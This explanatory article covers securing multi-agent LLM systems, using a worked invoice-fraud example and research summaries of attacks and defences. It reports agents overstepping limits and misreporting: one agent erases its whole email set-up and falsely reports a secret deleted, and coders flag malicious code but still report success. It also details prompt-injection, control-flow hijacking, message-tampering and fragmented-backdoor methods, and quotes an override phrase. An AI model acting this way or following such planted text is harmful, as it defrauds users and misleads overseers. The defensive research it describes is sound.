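# Red-teaming and control planes for securing multi-agent LLM systems

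## How orchestrated agent systems work and where attackers enter

A multi-agent LLM system is software in which several large language models (LLMs, the kind of AI behind chatbots) work on parts of one task. Companies use them to write code, answer customers, process loan applications and handle purchasing. The models can open files, run programs and send money, so an attacker who influences one of them may reach the files and money that the others control. Security teams look for such openings by red-teaming, which means attacking a system with permission. To limit the damage, they build a control plane, the part of the system that decides which models take part, what each may do and which actions go ahead.

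An agent is a language model that works in steps. At each step, it takes in the task and the results so far, then picks an action. It acts through tools, such as a browser, a code runner, an email account or a connection to a bank. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), by the Australian Signals Directorate and five other cyber security agencies from the US, the UK, Canada and New Zealand, also lists memory, outside data sources and a planning workflow among the usual parts. Some systems also create new agents by themselves when a sub-task needs one.

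The orchestrator splits the task, assigns the parts to agents and decides what happens next. It is often a language model itself. *The Orchestration of Multi-Agent Systems* (Adimulam, Gupta and Kumar, 2026) describes how an orchestrator handles a loan application. A planning unit divides the work into data extraction, risk assessment, compliance review and fraud screening, and a policy unit attaches the lending rules. An execution unit then runs the agents, some of them in parallel, while a shared store tracks progress. A quality unit checks the format of the combined result before it enters that store.

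### One invoice, step by step

Suppose a company's accounts assistant consists of an orchestrator and four agents. The file reader opens documents, the web reader fetches pages, the coder writes and runs short scripts, and the payments agent can instruct the company's bank. An employee types: "Pay the attached invoice from our paper supplier if it matches the order." The invoice is for £4,200. An attacker who has broken into the supplier's mailbox has added a line at the bottom in white text on a white background. In it, the attacker claims that the supplier has changed banks, gives the address of a web page with the new account number, and tells whoever processes the invoice to use that account.

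1. The orchestrator makes a plan: read the invoice, compare it with the order, pay.
2. The file reader opens the invoice and reports the amount, the goods and the change of bank.
3. The orchestrator replans. It adds a step that the employee never asked for and sends the web reader to the page.
4. The web reader returns an account number. The attacker wrote that page as well.
5. The coder runs a script that compares the invoice with the order. The figures match, and the coder writes a payment record containing the new account number.
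6. The payments agent takes the record and pays £4,200 to the attacker.

The attacker never touched the company's own systems, and each handover was routine. The hidden line itself never reached the payments agent. By step 6, the false account number was a field in a record from another agent it trusted. *SoK* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a review of 197 works on the security of multi-agent systems, describes an attack from the research literature that follows the same route. Outside content comes in, trusted agents relay it, and it reaches a coder or emailer agent with special privileges. Each step can look valid by itself, and the violation appears only when someone follows the origin of the data and the authority behind each action across the whole run.

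### Why the planted text works

The line in the invoice is a prompt injection, which is text planted in material an agent reads that the agent follows as an instruction. Engineers call the attack direct when the attacker types the text into the system and indirect when the attacker leaves it somewhere for the system to find. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, a December 2025 post by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a recruiting system that asks a model to score a CV. The candidate has hidden a sentence in the CV telling the model to ignore its previous instructions and approve the CV for interview.

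He compares the attack to SQL injection, in which someone types database commands into a web form. Programmers fixed that problem with "parameterised" queries, which prevent the database engine from ever treating the form's contents as a command. Language models have no such separation. A model receives the recruiter's instruction and the candidate's CV as one run of text and predicts what comes next. Training a model to rank instructions above data makes the attack harder, as does marking the data, but David C thinks a complete cure may never come. His judgement is unproven, though a designer who plans for it loses little if he is wrong.

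A confused deputy is a program tricked into misusing its own authority on behalf of someone who has less. The payments agent is one because it can instruct the company's bank, which the attacker cannot do. David C regards language models as "inherently confusable" deputies and advises planning as if the attacker could directly use every tool the model can call. He also passes on a rule from an online exchange between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista that when a model processes text from a party, its privileges should drop to that party's level. A supplier may ask for money but may not order a transfer, so an agent that has just read a supplier's invoice should not be able to order one either.

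The rule is clear for a single agent but harder to apply in a team, because the payments agent never opened the invoice. The system would have to track, through four handovers and a script, that the account number came from a stranger's web page, and the coder's payment record has no field for that.

### What the control plane does

Least privilege is the older principle that a program should have only the permissions its job requires. The six agencies describe a scenario without it, in which a company gives a purchasing agent broad access to finance systems, email and contracts to save trouble, and evaluates the permissions only once, at launch. An attacker takes over a minor tool that the agent uses and through it changes contracts and approves payments. The logs look legitimate because a trusted agent took every action. Checking permissions at every call is safer than checking only at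 startup, which the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners also warn against because an attacker can exploit an "allow" decision that is out of date.

Something other than the agent should make that check. *Faramesh* (2026) describes a control plane that separates proposing an action from executing it. Agents tend to combine the two, so when the model produces a payment instruction, the payment happens. With the control plane, the payments agent can only request a payment. Ordinary software then compares the request with a policy, such as "pay suppliers only at the account on file, and send any change of account to a person". The £4,200 request fails however persuasive the planted text was, because the software compares two account numbers and does not interpret the text.

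*KedgeFlow* (2026) divides a company's system into three planes. The agent plane covers reasoning, planning and workflows. The control plane covers policy, admission, authority and outcome tracking. The enforcement plane contains the gateway, the checkpoint where decisions take effect. Under this division, the orchestrator's planning belongs to the agent plane. Adimulam and colleagues follow a common, broader usage in which "control plane" means the entire orchestration layer, including planning. The narrower usage suits security better because an orchestrator built on a language model reads the same reports as its agents, and in step 3 a single planted line changed its plan. Authority over the bank account should sit outside the orchestrator, where planted text cannot change it.

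*Model-Native Computing Architecture* (2026) sends every irreversible action through a deterministic control plane, so that its log alone would be enough to reconstruct what an agent did. Wei (2026), in *Access Control for Agentic AI*, argues that the control plane for agents is authorisation, not model alignment (training the model to behave as people intend). Both proposals depend on a good policy. Under a policy that simply permits the payments agent to use the bank tool, the control plane would allow the fraud and log it.

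Wei's answer is to grant effects for a task, such as paying this supplier £4,200 for this order at the account on file, instead of permissions for a tool. A grant that narrow does stop the attack, but somebody, or some program, has to write it before the work starts, and agents choose their steps as they work. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026), a survey of the field, identifies the same problem for least privilege in general. An agent can pick among several plans that need different resources and disclose different information, so the smallest sufficient set of permissions depends on a choice the agent has not yet made.

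The check must also cover every action. Security engineers use the term reference monitor for an ideal check that nobody can bypass or tamper with, and complete mediation for the requirement that it cover every access. The accounts assistant could easily fail this requirement. The coder runs programs, and if its code runner has an open internet connection and can find the bank credentials, a script can call the bank directly without going through the gateway in front of the payments agent. Yang and colleagues give the same caveat for Maris, a system that places reference monitors on messages and tool calls between agents, since its protection assumes that the relevant traffic passes through them. *KedgeFlow* therefore also retains enforcement at the resource, which in the example would mean a check on the bank's side.

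### How agents reach tools and each other

The Model Context Protocol (MCP), one of two open standards that carry much of this traffic, connects agents to tools. An application called the host runs one client for each server, and each server offers a capability, such as access to a folder of invoices or a connection to the bank. Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026) makes the host responsible for keeping the full conversation, handling user consent and enforcing security policy. A server should receive only the context it needs and should not be able to see into other servers. However, the host combines what the servers return in the model's context, so a line from the invoice folder can still prompt a call to the bank server.

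Model Context Protocol (2026), the announcement of the protocol's July 2026 version, reports close to half a billion monthly downloads of its main developer kits. That version puts the name of the requested tool in the header of each web request, so a gateway can allow or refuse the call without reading the body. However, a gateway must also read the body to catch the invoice fraud, because the account number is there.

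Agent2Agent (A2A) connects agents to other agents. Ghumare (2026), in *A2A v1.0*, reduces it to four objects: an agent card, a small file describing what an agent does and how to reach it; a task; the messages about the task; and the artifact the task produces. The delegating agent sees only these objects, not the other agent's tools, memory, model or plan. If an outside provider ran the payments agent, the orchestrator would hand over the payment through A2A and would have to trust the provider's internal precautions. Version 1.0 became final in March 2026, and in August the project joined MCP under the Agentic AI Foundation. More than 150 organisations support A2A, according to the Linux Foundation's *A2A Protocol Surpasses 150 Organizations*, and some companies already run it in production.

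### Four starting positions for an attacker

Yang and colleagues classify attackers by where they start. An external adversary controls content or services outside the system, like the person who doctored the invoice. A user-level adversary acts through an authorised user interface. In an example from the six agencies, an insider asks a software-update agent to install a security patch and also clean up the firewall logs. The agent does both because its permissions cover both, even though the insider is not in the group allowed to access those logs. In the accounts office, this could be an employee who gets the assistant to pay an invoice above her own approval limit.

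A member adversary controls one or more of the agents. For example, a company that rents its web reader from a vendor cannot inspect the reader's instructions. If an attacker has tampered with them, the reader can return a false account number whenever another agent asks for a supplier's details, so the attacker doesn't need a doctored invoice. An infrastructure adversary controls something that all the agents share, such as the orchestrator, the message router, the stored records or the monitoring software. If this attacker can edit the supplier file and changes one account number, later payments to that supplier go to the wrong account. They still pass the check because the policy compares each payment with the account on file.

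Two member adversaries may differ in whether they can alter other agents' messages, write to shared records or pass on authority. A usable threat model therefore has to state what the attacker can change and for how long, as well as where the attacker starts and which property the defender wants to protect. The attacker's influence can also spread beyond where it entered. If the coder in the invoice example saves the new account number to the supplier file, the outsider's text is now in shared storage and will outlast the invoice. Yang and colleagues found that researchers evaluate the repair of this kind of leftover less directly than they evaluate prevention.

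### When the interaction is to blame

Suppose testers run the doctored invoice through the assistant and the money goes to the attacker. The failure might come from how the agents work together, or from one model that would have made the same mistake alone. To tell which, Yang and colleagues propose removing the relation between the agents and repeating the attack. For the invoice, the testers would give a single agent all four sets of tools and the same request.

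If the single agent pays the attacker as often as the team does, the failure is inherited and wasn't caused by splitting up the work. If it pays less often, the interaction between agents amplified an existing weakness. Amplification can also mean that the attack spreads further, lasts longer or gains more privilege. If the single agent never pays, the failure is composition-induced. For example, a single agent might notice the fraud because it sees both the hidden line and the strange web page, whereas in the team the file reader's summary drops the detail that would have revealed it.

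Whether a failure is inherited or composition-induced affects the remedy. A better model or tighter permissions may fix an inherited failure. Hardening each agent separately can leave a composition-induced failure in place, so the defence has to cover the handovers between agents.

This test does not work for some failures. If three agents must approve a payment independently and two of them collude, separating them removes the vote itself. Yang and colleagues call such failures structurally multi-agent. In these cases, the tester keeps the group and varies the relation between the agents, for instance by changing whether the approvers can read each other's answers. Even when removing the relation makes sense, it usually changes other things too. For example, a single agent with four sets of tools also has longer inputs and different instructions. The review recommends varying one feature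 at a time where possible, though most of the benchmarks it audits lack the comparison altogether.

Arif, Lou and Zheng (2026) describe a two-part attack in *Conjunctive Prompt Attacks in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*. One part is a key phrase in the user's request, and the other is a hidden template of extra standing instructions inside one remote agent. Each is meant to look harmless. The orchestrator splits the request into segments and sends each to an agent, and the attack fires only when the segment with the key reaches the agent with the template. They tested neither part, the key alone, the template alone, and both, with 50 runs per configuration, on three small models and three arrangements of connections between agents. With both parts, the attack succeeded in 23% to 33% of runs, depending on the model and averaged over the arrangements. After they optimised the placement of the parts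 and the routing, it succeeded in 60% to 65%. Success meant that a marker word appeared in the tampered agent's output, so no data or money moved.

This experiment used a formula to route segments. A segment about an account went to the tampered agent with probability α, or α + ρ (capped at 1) if it also contained the key. The optimisation tuned ρ, which a real attacker may not be able to control.

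Yang and colleagues credit the experiment with isolating a compositional effect directly. Arif and colleagues describe activation as near zero unless both parts are present, yet after full optimisation the template alone triggered activation in half the runs in one arrangement of Mistral-7B, compared with all runs when both parts were present. In the review's terms, that looks more like amplification. The two parts also meet inside a single agent, so the four conditions show that both parts matter, but not that a second agent does. Giving the whole request to one agent that carries the template would settle whether the second agent matters.

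## Attacks on the messages between agents

An orchestrator plans its next step from what the other agents report, so an attacker who influences a report can also influence the plan. In two attacks from 2024, Agent Smith and Prompt Infection, harmful content spread from one agent to the next. Yang and colleagues classify both as failures of containment. Later laboratory tests examine particular handovers more closely. Some of these attacks need only a web page or a database entry, while others require access to the traffic between agents or a tampered component inside the system.

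### False status reports

An agent that reads a file for the orchestrator returns the contents and a status, such as "done" or "permission denied". The orchestrator uses the status to choose which agent to call next. *Multi-Agent Systems Execute Arbitrary Malicious Code* (Triedman, Jha and Shmatikov, 2025) describes an attack on this status, called control-flow hijacking. The attacker controls only a file or a web page. In the simplest version, the file contains a fake error message saying that the file can be read only by running it as a program. The file reader passes the message on, and the orchestrator treats it as a real report from its own agent, changes its plan and has the file run. The code in the file then gives the attacker remote control of the user's computer. In the accounts office, the file would be an invoice that the file reader reports as unreadable until the coder executes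 it.

Triedman and colleagues tested three open-source multi-agent frameworks: AutoGen (with three types of orchestrator), Crew AI and MetaGPT. The models were GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Gemini 1.5 Flash, although Crew AI worked only with the OpenAI models. The researchers wrote three styles of fake error and two wordings of the user's request, and ran each combination ten times. They counted an attack as successful if the system reached the point of executing the harmful code.

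In the main attack, a web page led the agents to download a harmful file and open it. Triedman and colleagues put the average success rate at 45% to 64%, depending on the framework and orchestrator. The AutoGen figures in that range look too low because the summary table seems to have swapped the results for the web page with those for a file already on the computer. AutoGen's results for individual models average 67% to 77% for the web page and 58% to 64% for the local file. GPT-4o-mini ran the code every time under the AutoGen orchestrator that calls agents in a fixed order. A screenshot of the attack page, with no readable text behind it, worked in 27% to 36% of AutoGen runs. On Crew AI, the agents also compiled a profile of the user and sent it to the attacker in 3% to 65% of runs, depending on the models and on whether the attack came from a local file or the web.

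For comparison, three older prompt-injection templates succeeded in at most 1% of runs. When the user directly asked for the harmful action, the OpenAI models mostly refused, and the Gemini models accounted for 61 of the 67 successes. A model's refusal of a direct request was therefore poor evidence that a team built on it would be safe. The experiment is less informative about how much dividing the work contributed, because it compared different attack texts on the same teams and never tested a single agent with all the tools. Newer models have also replaced the GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 models it used.

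In some runs, an agent recognised the harmful code, but the system ran it anyway. In several Crew AI runs, the coder wrote warnings beside the harmful lines but reported success to the orchestrator, which then told the coder to execute them. In another run, the orchestrator itself noted that the file might be unsafe and decided to read it safely. It made a dummy file and practised on it, then returned to the attack file and executed it. An AutoGen coder refused to produce the malicious code, but the file reader then wrote some, with a comment warning against running it, and the code runner executed it.

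These are individual cases, and Triedman and colleagues give no rate for them, but the cases show a specific weakness in the handover. The coder's warning was in the code, while the orchestrator acted on the status message. A refusal also binds only the agent that makes it, so an orchestrator built to work around failures may get another agent to do the job.

### Requests from a fellow agent

Models may also be more compliant when a request comes from another agent. In *The Dark Side of LLMs*, Lupinacci, Pironti and colleagues (2025) tested 18 models in an agent that could run terminal commands. The command to install malware came from the user, from a hidden line in a document that the agent looked up, or from a second agent that had read such a document. In the last case, the attacker controls the document, and the agent that read it asks the other agent to run the command.

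Of the 18 models, 17 installed the malware when the user asked, 15 when the instruction was in the document, and all 18 when it came from another agent. Gemini 2.5 Pro, Llama 3.3 and Llama 4 resisted the instruction in the document but followed the one from the agent. Five models flagged the user's request as malicious but still carried it out, much like the Crew AI coder.

The scoring makes the gap between the three routes hard to judge. Lupinacci and colleagues called a model vulnerable after a single success in up to 18 runs, so "18 of 18" could describe models that almost always comply or models that rarely do. The request also reached the second agent as a bare command, without the persuasive text around it, and that agent's only job was to execute what the first one sent. The result could therefore reflect either obedience to an assigned role or special trust in other AI systems. The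 setup is risky under either explanation, because an agent that receives messages only from other agents has little basis for telling a poisoned command from a legitimate one.

### A leak through the orchestrator

Access rules do not necessarily stop such an attack. In *OMNI-LEAK*, Naik, Culligan and colleagues (2026) built a personnel system with an orchestrator, a database agent and an agent that sends email. The database had a public table and a private one containing social security numbers. Staff without the right privileges could not reach the private table through the system, or even learn that it existed, so an attacker without those privileges gained nothing by trying to persuade the agents.

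The attacker instead plants text in a department name in the public table. Later, a privileged employee asks an ordinary question, such as which department Mark works in. The database agent reads the planted text while looking up the answer and fetches the numbers from the private table, which the employee is allowed to see. It returns them to the orchestrator with an instruction to send them to an outside address, and the orchestrator passes the job to the email agent. Every access was within the employee's rights, but combining them caused the harm.

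Five models each went through 3,000 runs, with ten attack texts in two versions, five harmless questions and three database sizes. The attacker knew the private table's layout in one version but not in the other, which is more realistic. Without that knowledge, GPT-4.1-mini leaked the numbers about once every 7 to 9 questions, Gemini 2.5 Flash once every 14 to 20 and GPT-4.1 once every 34 to 56. Knowing the layout helped only a little. The reasoning model o4-mini leaked only in the smallest database and only to an attacker who knew the layout, about once in 500 questions. Claude Sonnet 4 never leaked by email. All five models date from 2025 or earlier, and their makers have since replaced them.

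Naik and colleagues point out that even one leak in 500 questions could expose a company of 100 people within five days, if each person asks one question a day that touches the planted text. Users might notice a problem before then, since the attacks also disrupted ordinary answers. On the medium database, GPT-4.1 answered 98% of the harmless questions correctly without an attack and about 65% with one.

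Tests with mixed models showed that a handover between agents can hide an attack. With GPT-4.1-mini as the downstream agents and Claude Sonnet 4 as the orchestrator, the system leaked once every 6 to 16 questions, although Sonnet 4 had blocked every email attack when it filled all the roles. The weaker model had paraphrased the planted instruction, and the orchestrator did not detect the attack in the paraphrase. When the roles were reversed, four of six settings produced no leaks. A strong model therefore protects the system better when it reads the outside text than when it only orchestrates.

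Naik and colleagues also tested the database agent without an orchestrator, so that the user queried it directly. Neither this set-up nor the one with an orchestrator that they compared it to included an email agent, so the attacker's goal became copying the private data into the public table. GPT-4.1 did this once every 167 to 250 questions without an orchestrator and once every 42 to 63 with one. Claude Sonnet 4 never did it without an orchestrator but occasionally did with one. Gemini 2.5 Flash leaked no more often with an orchestrator, and slightly less often on the larger databases. In Yang and colleagues' terms, the interaction amplified the weakness in GPT-4.1 but not in Gemini, so test results for one model in a team do not carry over to another.

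### Altering messages in transit

*Red-Teaming LLM Multi-Agent Systems via Communication Attacks* (He, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack called Agent-in-the-Middle, which changes only the messages sent to one agent, the victim, without altering the agents, tools or documents. The attacker must be able to read and rewrite those messages, for instance from the network between two companies' servers. The attacker knows the team's task but not which models it uses or how the agents connect. The victim then passes the attacker's influence to other agents through its replies, which are genuine messages based on false input.

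A separate language model writes the false input in a loop:

1. It intercepts the messages on their way to the victim.
2. It compares them with its previous instruction and judges how far that instruction moved the team towards the attacker's goal.
3. It writes a new instruction that fits the victim's role and sends it to the victim.
4. The victim replies to the other agents, and their next messages start the loop again.

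He et al. call the second step reflection. In a debate, it lets the attacker respond to objections from agents that the attacker cannot reach directly. Their experiments vary the models, the victim's position and the persuasiveness of the instructions, but not reflection, so its contribution remains unknown.

The attacker tried to make the team either refuse its task or produce a particular wrong output, such as a multiple-choice answer shifted four letters, from B to F, or a program with an added function that scans the names of the user's files. He and colleagues built the teams in the AutoGen and Camel frameworks, with GPT-4o in every agent. The teams had four structures: a chain of three agents, a tree with two parents and two children under each, a complete group of three in which every agent talks to the others, and a group of four with random connections.

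The attack succeeded on more than 40% of tasks in every combination. Causing a refusal was easier, with success rates from 64% to 99%. Adding the file-scanning function worked on 73% to 99% of coding tasks, probably because an extra function leaves the requested program intact and gives the other agents little reason to object. Changing a quiz answer was harder, and success depended on the structure. On biology questions in AutoGen, the rate was 93.1% in the chain, 51.5% in the random group, 43.9% in the complete group and 40.7% in the tree. In a chain, the last agent receives messages only from the victim, so no other agent can contradict what the victim tells it.

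That ranking depends heavily on which agent is attacked. In the complete group, attacking the third speaker instead of the second raised the rate from 43.9% to 95.3%. In the tree, attacking a parent instead of a child raised it from 40.7% to 67.4%. Wording also mattered. The least persuasive version of the attack succeeded on only 13.6% of questions in the complete group. A team that discusses its answers may therefore look resistant because the testers chose an early speaker or a weak argument.

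He and colleagues also attacked two ready-made systems that imitate a software company. In MetaGPT, which works as a chain, the harmful function got into 76% to 100% of programs, whichever agent they targeted. In ChatDev, attacks on the agents playing the chief executive and the chief product officer never worked, while attacks on the chief technology officer and the programmer worked on 45% to 69% of tasks. He and colleagues attribute ChatDev's resistance to its fixed goal and output for each phase of work. However, the two vulnerable agents are also the ones that take part in the coding phase, so involvement in coding may explain some of the difference.

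This result also comes from a model that has since been replaced, GPT-4o. Another limit is that digital signatures would let a recipient detect a message altered on the network, though they would not help if the attacker had taken over the sender.

### Harm split into fragments

The attacks described so far send a recognisably harmful instruction through at least one agent. Splitting an attack into pieces makes each piece harder to spot. The conjunctive attack from the previous section is split between a key phrase and a hidden template, though on small models the template alone sometimes triggered it.

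Arif and colleagues repeated the test on two stronger models, Llama 4 Scout and GPT-5-mini. The key phrase and the template together succeeded in 19% of runs on Llama 4 Scout and 22% on GPT-5-mini when the phrase had no routing advantage. The rates rose to 69% and 73% when the simulated router strongly favoured sending the phrase to the tampered agent. The phrase alone succeeded in 3% to 5% of runs, and the template alone in 2% to 4%.

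Those single-fragment controls are much cleaner than the ones for the small models, but the scoring is puzzling. The stated rule for these runs counts a success only if the phrase is present, so a run with the template alone could never succeed, yet the results list a few that did. The controls support the claim that the parts work together, though there is some doubt about how the false alarms were counted. Success again meant only that a marker word appeared.

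*Collaborative Shadows* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2025) splits an attack program among the tools of several agents. The attacker has to tamper with those tools, submit a specially written request and read the agents' memories. During the task, each tampered tool adds an encrypted fragment to its normal output, and the agent stores it. The request steers an agent that holds private data towards the tool with the central fragment, which absorbs the data. After the task, the attacker collects the fragments from the agents' memories, decrypts them and assembles the program. In the experiment, the program copied made-up private data to a test storage area.

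The attack succeeded in 95% to 100% of attempts on five models, including GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and in none of the clean runs. Accuracy on the legitimate task changed by at most five percentage points. Zhu and colleagues compare the complete attack with clean runs, not with runs containing a single fragment. However, their design prevents assembly if any fragment is missing.

This tests influence between agents less directly than the success rate suggests, because no agent has to persuade another and the orchestrator mainly contributes by calling the right agents during one task. Anyone who can read all the agents' memories already has extensive access. Splitting the payload mainly helps the attacker conceal it. *Early Detection of Distributed Backdoors in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026), a follow-up on the same kind of attack, explains that detection is difficult for a monitor because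 the task appears to succeed and no single observation contains the whole payload.

### Single agents and teams on newer models

*From Monoliths to Swarms* (Malla and Siby, 2026) is the closest 2026 counterpart to the hijacking experiment. It adds the comparison between a single agent and a team that the earlier experiment lacked, though it does not rerun the original attack. Malla and Siby gave the same tasks and tools to a single agent and to a CrewAI team, using two Claude and two GPT models. The team had a dispatcher, an agent that managed passwords, and five specialists that could delegate to one another.

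In one scenario, an online shop returns an error at checkout. The attacker has written a forum post that recommends fixing it by saving the data that keeps the user logged in and uploading it to a "validation" site. The research agent finds the post and passes the job to the file agent, which uploads the file without checking its contents or destination. This was easier for the attacker than the 2025 hijacking tests in one respect, because the user had told the system to search online for fixes and apply them.

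In a second scenario, a link in an email leads to a fake Amazon login page. The shopping agent asks the password manager to log in, and the password manager submits the real password. The table gives the share of runs in which the attacker received everything. Each figure is based on 36 runs.

| Model | Login data, single agent | Login data, team | Password, single agent | Password, team |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
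| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 53% | 75% | 100% | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 6% | 58% | 97% | 100% |
| GPT-5.2 | 75% | 47% | 100% | 92% |
| GPT-5.4 | 58% | 67% | 11% | 69% |

Splitting the work made a large difference where the single agent was good at resisting (Sonnet 4.6 with the login data and GPT-5.4 with the password) and little difference where the single agent nearly always failed. The GPT-5.2 team did better than the single agent on login data, but not because it spotted the attack. In 22 of the 26 failed attacks on GPT teams that Malla and Siby examined, an agent had wrongly concluded that it lacked a tool, so a better-coordinated team might have completed the theft.

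A third attack works only against teams of agents. One website gets an agent to reveal its role, and a second website tells another agent to hand a task back to the first agent. The two delegations block each other and the run crashes. Without extra safety instructions, the attack succeeded in 100% of runs on Sonnet 4.5, 83% on GPT-5.2 and 58% on GPT-5.4. It never succeeded on Sonnet 4.6, which usually warned the user, though only after telling the first website its role. The crash depends on how Crew AI handles unfinished delegations, so it may not occur in other frameworks.

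Malla and Siby also gave every agent safety instructions, such as ignoring directions found in web content. For the login data, these instructions cut the attack success rate to zero on three of the four models with a single agent, but on only one with a team. With the instructions, the single agent often didn't open the attacker's post, but the teams kept opening it. Newer models have since replaced all four, so the percentages will have changed, but a safety prompt that worked on one agent would need to be tested again before anyone relied on it in a team.

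## Red-teaming agent networks in use

In the experiments described so far, researchers chose the agents, the task and the attack, and usually repeated each run many times. In a system that people already use, agents have weeks of saved memory, work for different people and share services that nobody designed for communication. Testers who attack such a system can find attack routes that a laboratory test would leave out, but they learn much less about how often each route works.

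*Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler et al., 2026) describes an exercise in which twenty AI researchers spent two weeks trying to break six agents that had email accounts, saved memory and the ability to run commands. One agent, Ash, agreed to keep a secret for a researcher who was not its owner. When she asked it to delete the email about the secret, it had no tool for doing so, and with her approval it erased its whole email set-up instead. Ash then reported that the secret was gone, so a test that scored only its answers would have recorded a success. However, Ash's owner could still see the message in the mailbox on the provider's website, and he had to reinstall the email software.

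### Setting up an exercise

The owner and the testers first agree on a scope, which lists the agents, accounts and services the testers may attack and the people they must leave alone. Shapira and colleagues gave each agent its own virtual machine (a simulated computer in a data centre) so that it could install programs without reaching anyone's personal files. But one agent, Ash, could still post on Moltbook, a public social network for agents, and it published an account of its first week there that named six researchers without their consent.

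Next, the testers plant seeded secrets, which are fake private data that are harmless if leaked and easy to recognise. Shapira and colleagues invented an owner called Daniel Varga and put his social security and bank account numbers in an ordinary email about returning some shoes. A researcher with no authority over the agent then tried to get them. The agent refused when he asked directly for the social security number, but when he asked for the emails, it gave him the full text, including the number. In the accounts assistant from the invoice example, testers could plant a different fake account number in each of the supplier file, the invoice folder and the coder's memory, so that a leaked number would identify the store it came from.

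The rules must also state whether testers may, for instance, impersonate an owner, overload a server or contact outsiders. The rules in this exercise were loose. One researcher stopped the email server from working by sending ten emails with attachments of about 10 MB each. After the two weeks, she posed as Ash's owner and got it to send a false accusation against an invented person to its entire mailing list. A company would want to decide in advance whether to allow either kind of test, since its staff depend on the server and real people read the emails.

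Logs should come from the systems that the agents act on, because an agent's own report can be wrong, as Ash's was. They should also include failed attempts, or nobody can work out how often an attack succeeds.

Finally, a stopping rule specifies what ends a test, who ends it and who may restart it. During the exercise, an owner saw two agents in what looked like an endless exchange, panicked and shut one down. In fact, a user had been prompting them every few messages. The researchers then tried to create a real loop by telling two agents to respond to each other's posts. The conversation lasted at least nine days and used about 60,000 tokens (the word fragments that models process), roughly the length of a short book. That is little computation, but neither agent had a condition for stopping, and one set up a permanent background job to check for new messages.

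### A platform with more than 100 agents

Microsoft Research's *Red-teaming a network of agents* (2026) covers a larger network of more than 100 agents on an internal platform, each acting for a person. The agents ran on GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and versions of GPT-5, and a timer woke each one every few minutes. They posted in a forum, sent private messages, arranged meetings, traded goods and paid each other. The platform already limited tool use, made agents wait 30 minutes between posts and restricted those with low reputation scores. Microsoft Research identified four network-level risks.

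**Propagation** means that an attack passes from agent to agent without further help. The testers sent one agent a message, framed as a relay game, with instructions to fetch its owner's private wallet data, send the data back, pick another agent from the directory and forward the instructions. The message was an ordinary request, far simpler than the self-replicating texts a trained attacker model can produce. All six agents in the test group complied. The message then returned to the first agent and kept circulating for more than twelve minutes, until the agents reached their action limits. This used over 100 model calls, which the platform billed to the victims' owners.

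**Amplification** occurs when other agents make a false claim look credible. The testers manipulated one agent into posting that another was behaving suspiciously, and nudged a few more to vote and comment. The post drew 299 comments from 42 agents, some of which invented supporting evidence. One agent that objected received more downvotes than upvotes. The comment count overstates unprompted participation, because the first agent wrote 108 of the comments and the testers had recruited some of the other agents.

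In **trust capture**, the attacker takes over how agents check claims. The testers registered three agents with official-sounding names. Each contacted a victim agent about the same invented audit and named the other two as able to confirm it. One victim received all three messages within eight seconds and replied with the names of five agents it had messaged privately and a summary of each conversation. Another added the attacker's text to its own standing instructions. Many agents complied and some refused, but Microsoft Research doesn't give counts.

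**Invisibility** means that nobody can trace the attack from a single agent's position. The testers told one agent that it was a second agent's "onboarding buddy" and should report back on the second agent's set-up. The first agent wrote its own friendly questionnaire, and within five messages the second had disclosed its owner's disability accommodation, medical schedule, pharmacy and emergency contact. The questionnaire contained no trace of the attacker. Paraphrasing had hidden an attack in the same way in Naik and colleagues' laboratory tests.

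Microsoft Research states that testing agents in isolation could not reproduce these attacks. That is true of how the attacks spread, but every attack also relies on a step that one agent takes alone. A tester could ask a single agent for its owner's wallet data, or ask the second agent directly for the medical schedule. Microsoft Research doesn't report such a comparison, so it is unclear how much of the leakage was inherited, in Yang and colleagues' sense, and how much the network added.

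Some agents also resisted the attacks during the exercise. One agent, with only a general instruction to protect its owner's data, began posting warnings about suspicious content. Another wrote a privacy manifesto that became a top post, and other agents later echoed its wording when they refused attacks that had worked before.

Microsoft Research proposes several further defences but did not test them. They include limits on how many times agents can forward a message and records of where information came from. A forwarding limit would probably have cut the relay game short, since the agents passed on the same instructions. It would do less against the questionnaire, because software would have to recognise a newly written message as the continuation of an old one.

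### How the smaller exercise compares

Four of the agents that Shapira and colleagues tested ran on Kimi K2.5 and two on Claude Opus 4.6. People prompted most of the agents' actions, partly because the scheduling software often failed. As a result, most of the eleven main cases involve one person manipulating one agent, and the study provides less evidence about spread between agents than Microsoft Research's does.

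The clearest case of an attack spreading between agents began when a researcher persuaded the agent Ash to write a "constitution" with him for its Discord server. Ash saved a link to the document in its memory, but the researcher could still edit the text. He added "holidays" with special rules, and on one of them Ash emailed another agent to try to make it shut down. Ash also removed people from the server after the researcher added a list of banned members. Without being told to, Ash sent the link to another agent. Shapira and colleagues don't report that the agent that received the link obeyed the document or that the shutdown email worked. The case therefore shows that Ash shared the document used to manipulate it, but not that the attack worked on any other agent.

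More obvious attacks failed. An agent refused to broadcast an encoded message designed to infect other agents, ignored instructions inside an image, and rejected more than 14 variations on fake administrator commands. Triedman and colleagues had also found old injection templates less effective than believable error messages.

Warnings spread here too. Two agents, Doug and Mira, received the same request to move a file, and only Mira complied. When they later posted summaries of their work, Doug warned Mira that the request was part of a pattern, and Mira said it would refuse such requests in future. In another test, a researcher emailed both agents, claiming to be their owner and saying that an impostor had taken over the owner's accounts. The agents correctly rejected the email, but they checked it by asking the Discord account that might have been stolen, and then treated each other's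 agreement as evidence. Agreement among several agents is poor evidence if they all rely on one source, a weakness that the fake auditors on Microsoft's platform also exploited.

### Few repetitions and no control group

Neither exercise provides a failure rate. Shapira and colleagues aimed to show that vulnerabilities exist, which takes only one example, and they did not record every failed attempt. Several researchers failed to impersonate an agent's owner before one succeeded by copying the owner's display name and opening a new private channel. The published case does not show how often that method works.

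Microsoft Research counts what happened within each attack but does not report repeating an attack under the same conditions. Even "six out of six" is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the six results are not independent. Each agent in the relay got its message from the one before, so a refusal by the second agent might have kept the attack from reaching the other four.

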